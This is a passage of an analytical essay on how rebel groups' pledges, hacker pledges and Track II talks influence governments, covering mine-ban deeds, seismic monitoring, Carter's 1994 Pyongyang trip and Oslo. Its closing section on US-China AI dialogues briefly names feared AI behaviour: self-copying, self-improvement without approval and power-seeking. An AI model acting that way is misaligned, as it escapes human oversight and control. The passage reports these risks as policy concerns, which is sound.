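One investigation concerned Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia whose authorities had signed the deed in 2002. In November 2006 UN monitors reported that Puntland had received 180 anti-personnel mines from Ethiopia. Puntland and Ethiopia both denied this, and the monitors did not reply when Geneva Call asked for their source. In July 2007 a Geneva Call team inspected several of the military camps the monitors had named. The only banned mines it found were 48 that Puntland had declared three years earlier, which a British demining organisation destroyed in 2008. The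 same organisation and a local partner later destroyed another 460. Bongard and Somer do not explain where these came from, and they concede that it is very hard to know whether a group has declared everything.

In 2002 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, admitted using bombs that its fighters set off by pulling a string. It thought the deed allowed them. Geneva Call decided that the deed banned these bombs because a victim could sometimes trigger one by accident, and the group agreed to stop using them. Bongard and Somer report only one case in which Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a violation, and it involved this group.

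The Philippine government had kept the foreign experts on the 2002 mission away from the places they needed to see. When new allegations arose in 2008, the rebels quickly agreed to another inspection. Geneva Call then persuaded the government to allow it, arguing that as a member of the Ottawa Convention it had to ensure respect for the ban on its own territory. The rebels' promise gave Geneva Call an occasion to invoke this existing duty.

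An armed group that breaks a deed mainly risks public exposure. Geneva Call first raises a violation privately with the group. In the most serious cases it may break off dialogue, report the violation publicly and repudiate the deed, but it says it has never done so. A group that does not care about its reputation therefore has little to fear from breaking a deed.

### Why a government might follow

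Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, published in 2018, modelled the decisions of a government and an armed group at war with each other. The moves come in this order:

1. The government decides whether to join the Ottawa Convention.
2. The group decides whether to sign the deed.
3. If only the group has signed, the government gets a second chance to join.
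4. Each side that has signed decides whether to comply.

In the model, a side that gives up mines suffers a military loss, w, and the other side gains the same amount. A side that signs and keeps using mines avoids this loss but faces an expected penalty, c, which depends on the chance of being caught. A signatory therefore complies when c exceeds w.

The government's decision whether to join also affects its reputation. It gains r if it joins first and nothing if it joins after the group. If it refuses after the group has signed, it loses 2r. If neither side signs, its reputation does not change. Armed groups get no reputational payoff, because Gleditsch and colleagues assume that nobody expects them to sign anything.

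The table covers a government that would comply if it joined. It leaves out any benefit from the group's restraint, since that benefit is the same in the last two rows and does not affect the choice between them.

| What the government does | Payoff | w = 3, r = 2 | w = 3, r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays out, and the group does not sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joins first | r − w | −1 | −2 |
| Joins after the group has signed | −w | −3 | −3 |
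| Refuses after the group has signed | −2r | −4 | −2 |

If the government expects the group to do nothing, it joins only when r − w is greater than 0, which means that r is greater than w. After the group has signed, it joins when −w is greater than −2r, which means that w is less than 2r. The group's signature therefore changes the government's decision when

r < w < 2r.

With w = 3 and r = 2, the government would not join unprompted, because joining would leave it at −1 instead of 0. Once the group has signed, the government loses 3 by joining and 4 by refusing, so it joins. With r = 1, it loses only 2 by refusing, so it stays out whether or not the group signs.

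This result depends on the assumption that a government loses twice as much reputation by refusing to follow the group as it would gain by joining first. If it lost only r, it would follow the group when r exceeded w, but then it would have joined without the group's prompting. The group's signature can change the decision only if looking worse than its rebels hurts a government's reputation more than joining first helps it. That seems plausible, but Gleditsch and colleagues assume it rather than measure it.

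The group's signature may also lead the government to make a promise it does not intend to keep. Suppose w is 3 and r is 1, but the government expects a penalty of only 1.5 for cheating. It would rather join and cheat, and lose 1.5, than refuse and lose 2. The government would then join the campaign while its soldiers went on laying mines.

In the model, a group signs because it wants the government to give up mines too. Suppose that w is 3 and r is 2 for the government, and that the group loses 2.5 by giving up its own mines and gains 3 if the government follows. Signing is then worthwhile only if the group thinks the government is more than about 83% likely to comply, since 2.5 is about 83% of 3.

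The government can anticipate this. If it waits for the group to sign and then joins, it loses 3 and gains the 2.5 that the group gives up, for a total of −0.5. Joining first would leave it at −1, so it waits. If the group loses only 1 by giving up mines, waiting leaves the government at −2, so it joins first. The group then has no reason to sign, because it already has what it wanted. A record of who signed when would not show that the government joined because it expected the group to sign.

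Colombia fits this pattern. Its government joined the Ottawa Convention in 2000, and from 2006 Geneva Call tried without success to get the FARC guerrillas to sign a deed, though the FARC began removing mines in 2015 as part of the peace process. But five groups in Burundi, the Philippines and Turkey signed after their governments had joined, which should never happen under the model. A likely reason is that signing may be a rare chance for an armed group to gain formal recognition, as Gleditsch and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their article. If so, groups will sign whether or not it puts pressure on the government, and the government will have less reason to think that a signature is meant to pressure it.

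### How many governments followed

By 2009, the last year in the study, 41 groups had signed the mine deed, 36 of them before their government joined the treaty. Only three of those 36, in Iraq and Sudan, had governments that joined by 2009. The other 33 were in five countries that had not joined, though one of them, Somalia, has joined since.

| Country | Groups that signed first, by 2009 | The government and the treaty |
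| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudan | 1 | Joined in 2003 |
| Iraq | 2 | Joined in 2007 |
| Somalia | 17 | Joined in 2012 |
| Myanmar | 6 | Still outside |
| Iran | 6 | Outside at the end of 2025 |
| India | 3 | Still outside |
| Morocco | 1 | Outside at the end of 2025 |

Three of the seven governments eventually followed, but each may have had other reasons. The two Iraqi groups were Kurdish parties that signed in 2002, when Saddam Hussein was in power. Iraq joined after a US-led invasion overthrew him, and both parties had places in the new government. In Somalia, no government controlled much of the country when the groups signed, and the country joined a decade later. The 17 Somali signatures therefore add only one doubtful case to the evidence.

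Sudan is the strongest evidence for the model. Its government signed the treaty in 1997 but ratified it only in 2003, two years after the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, the main southern rebel force, signed the deed. But by 2003 the two sides were negotiating peace, which probably made mines less useful to both. The rebels had also stopped using mines before they signed the deed.

The Polisario Front did what a signatory should do and by January 2019 had destroyed 20,493 stockpiled mines, the last it held. Its opponent, Morocco, remained outside the treaty. In Myanmar, the army and armed groups both increased their use of mines, and The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reports over 2,000 incidents there, more than in any other country. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* of the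 ban lists India and Myanmar among the countries that appear to maintain the capacity to produce mines.

Gleditsch and colleagues also compared how often governments joined with and without an armed group having signed first. Governments joined three times after a group had signed and five times when none had, although the second situation was about four times as common. The higher rate after a group had signed favours the model, but the numbers are tiny. By a rough calculation, if a group's signature made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in five.

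Their more detailed analysis gives little support to the idea that reputation drives governments. They expected democracies to care more about looking bad and so join more readily, but found no such effect. The military disadvantages of giving up mines mattered more clearly. Governments that had used mines were less likely to join, and groups with few troops or firm control of territory, which presumably need mines more, were less likely to sign.

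The study also found that a government's past use of mines made it less likely to join before a group had signed, but had no significant effect afterwards. *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, suggests that the group's signature may have eased the government's worry about losing a military advantage. But the estimate for the period after signing rests on only eight observations, too few to detect an effect even if there was one.

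The pressure may also be weakening. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, with Finland and Poland to follow in early 2026. They cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which in the model means they had raised their estimate of w. Their departure may also lower r for everyone else, because a government outside the treaty is now in the same position as more well-regarded states. If r falls from 2 to 1 in the example above, the rebels' signature no longer leads the government to join. Some governments still join. Lebanon did so in 2026 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times*, 2026), although no Lebanese group was among the 41 early signatories.

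### Whether signing changed the use of mines

A signature matters to people who live near a minefield only if somebody stops laying mines. To test whether signatures lead to this, Gleditsch and colleagues assembled 666 "dyad-years" from places where Geneva Call was active between 2000 and 2009. Each dyad-year covers one government and one armed group in one year.

Governments that had joined the treaty used mines less than governments that had not, while armed groups that had signed deeds used them about as much as groups that had not. This comparison does not establish what effect the treaty or the deeds had, because the parties chose whether to sign. Nilsson's study of peace agreements has the same selection problem.

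An invented example shows how this could hide the effect of a deed. Suppose that some armed groups are heavy users of mines, using them in 80% of years, while the others use them in 40%. Geneva Call concentrates on the heavy users, and those that sign cut their use to 50% of years. A quarter of the groups that don't sign are heavy users, so non-signatories also use mines in 50% of years on average. Signatories and non-signatories now use mines at the same rate, although the deed has greatly reduced use among those that signed.

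Gleditsch and colleagues therefore used a trivariate probit model to estimate three things together: whether the government joins, whether the group signs, and whether either uses mines. The model allows unmeasured factors to affect all three. In this model, groups that signed the deed were significantly less likely to use mines. The estimates also suggested that groups inclined to sign were otherwise more likely to use mines, as in the invented example. This makes sense, since Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used them.

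But Geneva Call also refuses groups that cannot control their fighters, and this could make the deeds look more effective than they are. A disciplined group that has already decided to give up mines can easily sign, as the Sudanese rebels showed. The statistical method can correct for such differences only if its assumptions about unmeasured factors are right, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

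The treaty's apparent benefit for governments was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for their choice to join. The estimate barely moved, from −0.65 to −0.55 (negative numbers mean less use of mines), but its margin of uncertainty nearly doubled. Gleditsch and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they describe the effect as disappearing. The treaty may well have restrained governments, but these data cannot show whether it did. In a working paper with an earlier version of the analysis, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2011) reported that governments that joined were *more* likely to keep using mines. Such a large change suggests that the result for governments depends heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

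The data have other weaknesses. The measure of mine use includes bombs detonated by remote control, which a group can use without breaking the deed. For 212 of the 666 dyad-years, it is unclear whether the group was still politically active and armed. Still, the finding about deeds held up in most of the checks that Gleditsch and colleagues ran, such as leaving out Somalia or keeping only groups that Geneva Call had contacted.

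The same analysis found no significant effect of a group's signature on its government's use of mines, which is the most direct measure of whether the promise influenced the government. It also found that groups used mines more when their government had joined the treaty. The model does not predict this, because it assumes that a group's compliance depends only on what the group itself stands to lose. Perhaps governments facing rebels who rely on mines are especially keen to join a ban. If so, the rebels' use of mines would explain the government's signature, and the method has not fully separated this effect from the effect of the signature on the rebels.

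The evidence that a deed affects the group that signs it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects the government. Even the finding about the group rests on one study, which covers only mines and whose data end in 2009. A group can give up mines and keep its other weapons, so a deed on sexual violence or the treatment of children may work quite differently.

### Hackers in the war in Ukraine

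After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, civilians on both sides joined groups that attacked the enemy's computer systems. Many volunteers had never met, and some worked from other countries. In October 2023 Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, both ICRC advisers, published eight rules for them on *EJIL: Talk!*, a blog about international law.

The rules apply existing humanitarian law to hacking. Among other things, they prohibit hackers from attacking civilian targets or hospitals and from releasing malicious software that spreads by itself and damages civilian and military systems alike. Hackers must obey the rules even if the enemy does not, so they cannot make their commitment conditional on the enemy's compliance. Rodenhäuser and Vignati added four duties for states, including not encouraging civilian hackers to break the law.

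Within days, groups on both sides made promises to the BBC. Killnet was a pro-Russian group that knocked websites offline by overloading them. Its leader, who called himself Killmilk, first asked why he should listen to the Red Cross but then said he accepted its rules. A spokesman for the IT Army of Ukraine said it would make its best efforts to follow them, even if this put it at a disadvantage. Anonymous Sudan, another group that attacked websites, told the BBC the rules were not viable.

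Neither Killmilk nor the spokesman had the control that Geneva Call requires before a group may sign a deed. The IT Army published lists of targets online for volunteers to attack from their own computers. Its organisers could leave a hospital off the lists, but they could hardly discipline an anonymous volunteer who attacked one anyway. Killnet was a loose collection of groups under a shared name, and Killmilk announced his retirement that December.

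Killnet announced attacks on Israeli government websites on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. Later that month the IT Army claimed to have disrupted internet providers in Crimea and other occupied areas, saying that Russian forces used them, though civilians used them too. Whether either operation broke the rules depends partly on whether making a website unavailable counts as an attack, and on how far the Russian military relied on the providers. A group that had signed a deed would have had to answer Geneva Call's questions about such an incident, but neither group had agreed to let anyone investigate.

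The hackers' promises also put less pressure on governments than a mine deed can. A government outside the Ottawa Convention can respond to its rebels' deed by joining, and everyone can see whether it has. Russia and Ukraine had no comparable treaty on hacking to join, and humanitarian law already bound both. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off millions of customers. Ukraine's security service blamed a unit of Russian military intelligence, over which Killnet had no authority.

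## How unofficial negotiators' terms are adopted or rejected by governments

Killnet's leader gave his word to a journalist, and no Russian official had to respond. Unofficial negotiators, by contrast, usually work out terms for ending a conflict or controlling a dangerous technology in the hope that the governments with authority over the matter will accept them.

Diplomats call official negotiations Track I. Track II consists of talks on a conflict or policy between people who do not officially represent their governments, such as academics, retired officers and former ministers. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term in 1981, but *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes the lack of a widely accepted definition as a possible weakness of the field. A private envoy is an individual who carries messages or terms between governments without the power to commit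 either, even if the envoy has a government's permission to travel.

### What a government can do with the terms

Terms reach a government when someone takes them to an official. A professor may brief a minister who was once her student, or join the government herself. Officials can then adopt, amend, ignore or publicly disown the terms.

Unofficial talks can also pass ideas to governments without producing an agreed text. *Arms Control Physics*, by the physicist von Hippel, describes scientists' meetings that sometimes served as an informal channel between Washington and Moscow. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. Eight years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences, though the dates alone do not show that the conversations led to it.

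A government can ignore a private text at little cost, so it will adopt only terms that it prefers to having no deal. Publicity changes this. Let v be what the terms are worth to the government compared with no deal, d what it loses by refusing them in public, and a what it loses by appearing to follow a private citizen's lead. It accepts terms that have become public when v − a > −d, which means

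v > a − d.

If d is 3 and a is 1, the government accepts any terms worth more than −2, including some it dislikes. If d is 1 and a is 3, it accepts only terms worth more than 2, so it refuses some it likes. Publicity therefore helps unofficial negotiators only if refusing their terms would embarrass the government more than following them would. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy notes that Track II talks rarely become public, and this may be one reason.

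A government may do better by amending an unofficial negotiator's terms than by adopting or rejecting them outright. It can welcome the agreement and then announce its own interpretation of the terms, which avoids the embarrassment of refusing and makes the deal more valuable to it.

| Case | Who spoke | Mandate | What they proposed | Who had to act | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
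| Cuba, 1962 | An American reporter and a Soviet intelligence officer | The officer had no known authority to make an offer | Soviet missiles leave Cuba, and the US promises not to invade | Both leaders | The leaders settled through other channels |
| Nuclear testing, 1986 | An American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Soviet approval, none from the US | Seismic stations near both countries' test sites | Both governments | The Soviet government endorsed the plan, and the US government obstructed part of it |
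| Oslo, 1993 | Two Israeli academics and a Palestinian official | A deputy minister's quiet support on the Israeli side | Principles for Palestinian self-government | Israel's government and the Palestinian leadership | Officials took over, rewrote the text and signed it |
| North Korea, 1994 | Jimmy Carter and Kim Il Sung | Carter had permission to travel, but no power to agree terms | A nuclear freeze in return for talks | Both governments | The US tightened the terms, and North Korea confirmed them |
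| Geneva, 2003 | Former ministers and other public figures | No power to commit either side | A full draft peace agreement | Israel's government and the Palestinian leadership | Israel's government rejected it |

### Seismic stations near the test sites

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted his country's nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. It also said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

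The accusation depended on geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from abroad than an equal American one (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). An 80-kiloton American test in 1965 in Alaska, where the rock transmits waves well, like Kazakhstan's, would have registered as 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the US government corrected for only about half of this difference when it judged Soviet tests. Measurements inside the Soviet Union could help settle the matter.

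Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, told a 1985 conference in Copenhagen that scientists could set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear tests without anyone's permission. However, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that he sought his government's approval over a weekend before signing an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. The Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group where Cochran worked, agreed to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the aim as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and puts the first year's cost to the group at $2.4 million.

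The Soviet government adopted the project within weeks. On 9 July 1986, in the resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, the CPSU Central Committee instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the government supported the agreement. It also put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to promote the project. The scientists' plan suited Gorbachev's campaign for a test ban, so he gave up little by adopting it.

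The Soviet government restricted the monitoring once it resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, ordering the Americans to switch off their equipment during tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported that Cochran had unsuccessfully asked Gorbachev for permission to keep it running. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), the shut-off orders became the first official notice of Soviet tests. A new agreement that June allowed the scientists to record the tests from five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site.

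The US government permitted the export of the seismometers but obstructed the American half of the plan. It would let Soviet scientists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with a cable in a nearby borehole. The Soviet government refused, because a method that needs a cable beside the bomb cannot detect a secret test and so has little use in enforcing a complete ban. NRDC offered to hand the whole project to the US government. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House rejected the idea. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a defence official was complaining at the same time that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for NRDC and had earlier helped to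 draft test-ban legislation in Congress.

The project had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC says its project helped persuade moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The cut-off did not survive negotiations with the Senate.

In 1988 the US and Soviet governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Accounts of its origin conflict. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits Cochran, von Hippel and their Soviet colleagues with proposing it, and Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* also traces it to NRDC. But the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits specialists from both countries'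 weapons laboratories, whom the governments had brought together in Geneva in 1987. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the administration described the experiment as a way to win Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX.

According to NRDC's own report, Reagan's first invitation to watch CORRTEX came in April 1986, a month before the scientists signed anything. The central American proposal in the official experiment therefore cannot have come from their agreement. The private project may still have made the Soviet government more willing to admit American instruments, or made it harder for Washington to keep refusing cooperation. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in 1990, with verification by both CORRTEX and seismic stations.

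The history of the seismic stations is easier to trace. Once American universities saw that the Soviet Union would admit seismic equipment, their consortium negotiated its own agreement. In April 1988 the consortium, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy set up a joint programme, with about 20 stations planned. The Geological Survey, a federal agency, was adopting an idea that the White House had rejected the year before.

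*The paradox of state strength* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, helps explain why the two governments responded differently. He argues that unofficial disarmament advocates had considerable success in the centralised Soviet system of the 1980s but became less effective after 1989, despite facing fewer constraints. In Moscow, a scientist who could persuade Gorbachev had little need to persuade anyone else, while NRDC had to deal separately with the Commerce Department, the State Department, the Pentagon and Congress.

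### Carter in Pyongyang

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed spent fuel from a reactor without letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it properly. The fuel contained plutonium that could be used in bombs, and the Clinton administration began seeking UN sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter, who had a standing invitation to visit North Korea, wrote to Clinton that he had decided to go. The BBC's *When Carter met Kim* reports that Vice-President Al Gore suggested changing this to "strongly inclined to go" and then obtained Clinton's permission. According to History News Network's *The Part of Jimmy Carter's Legacy Everyone Wants to Forget*, Carter would travel as a private citizen with no power to enter into agreements.

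On 16 June Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, told Carter that he would freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay if the United States resumed talks. Carter announced this live on CNN. CSIS's *Jimmy Carter's Post-Presidency Role in U.S.-North Korea Relations* reports that Carter later admitted using television to make it harder for the administration to back away. Thomas Hubbard, a US negotiator at the time, told VOA (2025) that Carter went on air before informing the government. But Robert Gallucci, the official in charge of the negotiations, confirmed to reporters that afternoon that Carter had told him about the interview beforehand.

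Carter had not obtained a promise from North Korea not to refuel the reactor, and fresh fuel could eventually yield more plutonium. According to The Diplomat (2025), the White House decided to interpret Kim's words favourably and leave it to North Korea to contradict that interpretation.

Gallucci then read out a statement, recorded in the White House's *Press Briefing by Assistant Secretary of State for Political and Military Affairs* (1994). He welcomed the message and defined a freeze as no refuelling, no separation of plutonium from the spent fuel, and continued inspections. A reporter asked whether this was an additional condition. Gallucci discouraged that reading but admitted he could not say these elements were part of the message Carter had passed on.

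National security adviser Anthony Lake telephoned Carter, who raised the matter with Kim again during a river cruise. Kim agreed not to refuel the reactor. A CNN crew filmed Carter telling Kim, wrongly, that the United States had stopped its drive for sanctions.

A file from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) shows how officials responded to Carter's talks with North Korea. In a draft memorandum of 18 June, they wrote that much of what Carter had heard was not new, though the freeze might be. They called their own reading a "best-light interpretation" and doubted that North Korea would accept it. They advised Clinton to tell Carter that North Korea must confirm the terms directly and officially. The final talking points changed the condition from a freeze to a verifiable freeze. In public, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) called Carter's news "preliminary reports"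 and repeated Gallucci's definition of a freeze.

On 22 June Clinton announced that North Korea had confirmed the freeze. In remarks printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), he denied making any concession beyond suspending the push for sanctions while the freeze lasted. Talks opened on 8 July, the day Kim died, and resumed under his son. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors in return for fuel oil and two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons material.

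The proposal for this exchange predated Carter's involvement. Gallucci told reporters that North Korea had made it in July 1993, when the US government agreed to help in principle. Carter obtained an offer that allowed both sides to return to the talks, and the administration then tightened the offer's conditions. The Carter Center's *North Korea* dates the agreement's collapse to 2002.

### Scali and Feklisov

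While his advisers argued about Carter's broadcast, Clinton recalled that Kennedy had received two letters, one conciliatory and one harsh, from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had answered the conciliatory one. Kennedy's officials had also relied on an unofficial channel that was much weaker than they believed.

On 26 October 1962, John Scali, a reporter for the American network ABC, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of Soviet intelligence there. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a deal in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba under UN supervision and the United States would promise not to invade the island. Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Scali back to say that the government saw real possibilities in the deal. A conciliatory letter from Khrushchev arrived that evening. Its terms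 were vaguer, and American officials interpreted them in light of Scali's report.

Feklisov later maintained that Scali had made the proposal. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali studied Soviet intelligence records and found no evidence that Moscow had told Feklisov to make an offer. His report on the lunch also arrived too late to influence the letter. The officials had inferred his authority from his position and the timing. Agency law would have required an act by the Soviet leadership itself that made him appear to speak for it.

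The mistake probably did little harm, because Khrushchev was moving towards similar terms anyway, and the leaders reached their agreement through letters and a meeting between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador. If his terms had been different, the United States might have counted on a concession that nobody in Moscow had offered. The request for official confirmation in 1994 guarded against this danger.

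### Oslo and the Geneva Initiative

Yair Hirschfeld, an Israeli academic, met Ahmed Qurei, a senior official of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), in London in December 1992. Israeli law still made such meetings a crime, a stricter rule than the Logan Act, but Israel's parliament repealed the ban in January 1993. That month Hirschfeld and another academic, Ron Pundak, began meeting Qurei in Norway with the help of Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute. Yossi Beilin, Israel's deputy foreign minister, quietly supported the academics. Qurei reported to the PLO's leaders, so only the Israeli side of the talks was unofficial.

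By March the participants had drafted a declaration of principles for Palestinian self-government. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin could still have disowned the talks as a conversation between professors. Under the earlier model, refusal would have harmed him little while the talks were secret, but being seen following them could have harmed him badly if they became public.

In May 1993 Israel sent Uri Savir, the director-general of its foreign ministry, and soon afterwards Joel Singer, a lawyer who questioned the draft closely and reworked it. Officials also negotiated letters of mutual recognition between Israel and the PLO, which the academics had no power to grant. Israel and the PLO signed the declaration in Washington that September. The academics' draft had allowed the Israeli government to learn what the PLO might accept before committing itself.

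Beilin tried again in 2003, when he was out of office and Ariel Sharon was prime minister. He and Yasser Abed Rabbo, a former Palestinian minister, led the groups that wrote the Geneva Initiative, a full draft peace agreement. It provided for a Palestinian state based on the 1967 lines with land swaps, divided sovereignty in Jerusalem, and left Israel to decide how many Palestinian refugees it would admit. The organisers launched the draft in Geneva and posted copies to Israeli households. Sharon's government rejected it, while the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, cautiously encouraged it but did not formally adopt it.

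Supporters maintain that the initiative still moved Israeli policy. The best evidence is a 2004 newspaper interview in which Dov Weisglass, Sharon's adviser, listed the initiative's growing popularity among the pressures that led Sharon to plan a withdrawal from Gaza. But Weisglass also presented the withdrawal as a way to put off negotiations on a Palestinian state. If he was right, the initiative helped bring about a policy designed to avoid the agreement it proposed. He was also defending the plan to Israelis who opposed giving up land, which gave him a reason to describe the alternative as a serious threat. His interview supports the claim that the initiative had influence, but not that the government adopted any of its terms.

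### When unofficial work reaches official talks

Researchers use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, people or draft terms from Track II into official negotiations. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) compared four initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians on water and Jerusalem, and found similarities in what they contributed to the negotiating process. Such contributions are more modest than supplying the terms of a settlement. They are also easier to miss, because a negotiator may use none of the text drafted at a workshop but still have learned there which proposals the other side would never accept.

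*Oslo and Its Aftermath*, by Çuhadar and Dayton, records Israeli and Palestinian practitioners' reflections on what had worked. Over about fifteen years, grassroots meetings that aimed to improve relationships had gradually replaced exchanges between senior people, which focused more on outcomes. The paper reports that practitioners shared beliefs about what helps ideas reach officials, but that nobody had yet validated those beliefs. It also found that practitioners did little planning for how their own ideas would reach officials.

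Organizers of unofficial dialogues often recruit influential participants who are close to decision-makers, as Hirschfeld and Pundak were to Beilin. Successful dialogues alone are poor evidence that this works. If, for example, 8 of 10 successful dialogues and 72 of 90 failed ones had such participants, the proportion would be 80% in both groups, and the connections would have made no visible difference.

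The failures are also harder to find. Suppose participants in the same 100 dialogues later write about 8 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. A researcher who relied on published accounts would find a success rate of 47%, when the true rate was 10%. Published accounts can also understate success, because officials may not disclose that their ideas came from a private source. Interviews reduce the problem only if researchers can find people from forgotten dialogues. Princeton University researchers interviewed 80 organisers and participants in several countries, a group likely to think well of the work.

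Later studies cover more than workshops. Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, apply the concept of transfer to other ways of taking part in peace negotiations. Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, records instances of effective transfer and obstacles to it in the wars in Yemen and Syria, and devotes an appendix to the difficulty of tracking transfer. A stronger test would register dialogues when they begin, along with the terms participants hope to pass on, and later compare these terms with official texts. It would also need to include what officials had already proposed, as the history of CORRTEX shows.

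### Whether private deals undercut official bargaining

Critics of Carter's trip thought he had weakened his own government. A Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (1994) questioned whether anyone was in charge. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* blames the visit for Clinton's decision to suspend the threat of sanctions. Hubbard also thought Carter had accepted positions that went beyond the administration's.

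The objection applies to bargaining in general. A threat of sanctions works only while the other side believes it, and Kim had less reason to believe it after a former president told him the sanctions effort had stopped. An adversary that can choose whom to talk to may also wait for a more generous visitor. Once it has heard better terms, it has less reason to accept the official ones, even if the visitor had no authority to offer them. Official negotiators may also find that the real negotiation took place without them, as the Israeli and Palestinian delegations in Washington did when others met in Norway.

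In Carter's defence, Gallucci had told reporters that sanctions were a means of bringing North Korea back to the table, so suspending them in return for a freeze used the threat for its intended purpose. Clinton had allowed the trip hoping to give Kim a way to retreat without humiliation, which an American official issuing demands could hardly provide. Lake was also able to correct the terms while Carter was still in the country. Hubbard himself credits Carter with averting a war.

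These arguments justify the visit better than they justify the broadcast. Carter could have carried Kim's offer home privately, leaving Clinton free to reject it or ask for more. He went on television to reduce that freedom. Whether this did harm depends on what Kim would have conceded under sanctions and how likely war was in the meantime, neither of which anyone can observe. NK News' *How Jimmy Carter helped prevent a devastating war with North Korea* (2025) credits Carter with helping to prevent a war but warns that such missions risk undermining the administration in office.

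The objection applies less to quiet talks such as those in Norway, because a government can let them fail without public consequences. There is still the danger, seen in 1962, that the other side will mistake a private opinion for an official offer.

### Unofficial dialogues on AI

Scientists and policy experts from China and Western countries have held several series of unofficial talks on artificial intelligence. One is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and has included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power improperly, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for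 AI emergencies and to support research on verifying safety claims.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which has included work on shared definitions. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. None of these participants could commit a government, but some of the Chinese participants advise theirs and so may have a route to officials somewhat like Velikhov's.

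The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in unofficial dialogues had discussed this subject, but the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment for their own weapons in 2022. As with CORRTEX, the idea already had an official source before the step that might be credited to unofficial talks.

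A closer match came in September 2024, when a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework. Its list of possible future risks included AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. This resembles the Beijing red lines of six months earlier, and the scientists behind those may have influenced the framework. But published research had raised the same concerns for years, and the framework describes a risk rather than adopting the prohibition the scientists had proposed.

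As of late 2026, the case that governments have adopted terms from these dialogues still rests mainly on resemblances of this kind. It is hard to find an official document that does for the red lines what the Central Committee's resolution did for the seismic stations. The seismic project also gave governments something to inspect. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded from their own experience that demonstrations and visits to important sites get far more attention from governments than papers do. The AI dialogues have so far produced mostly papers.

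## How scientists' and industries' own rules reach non-members

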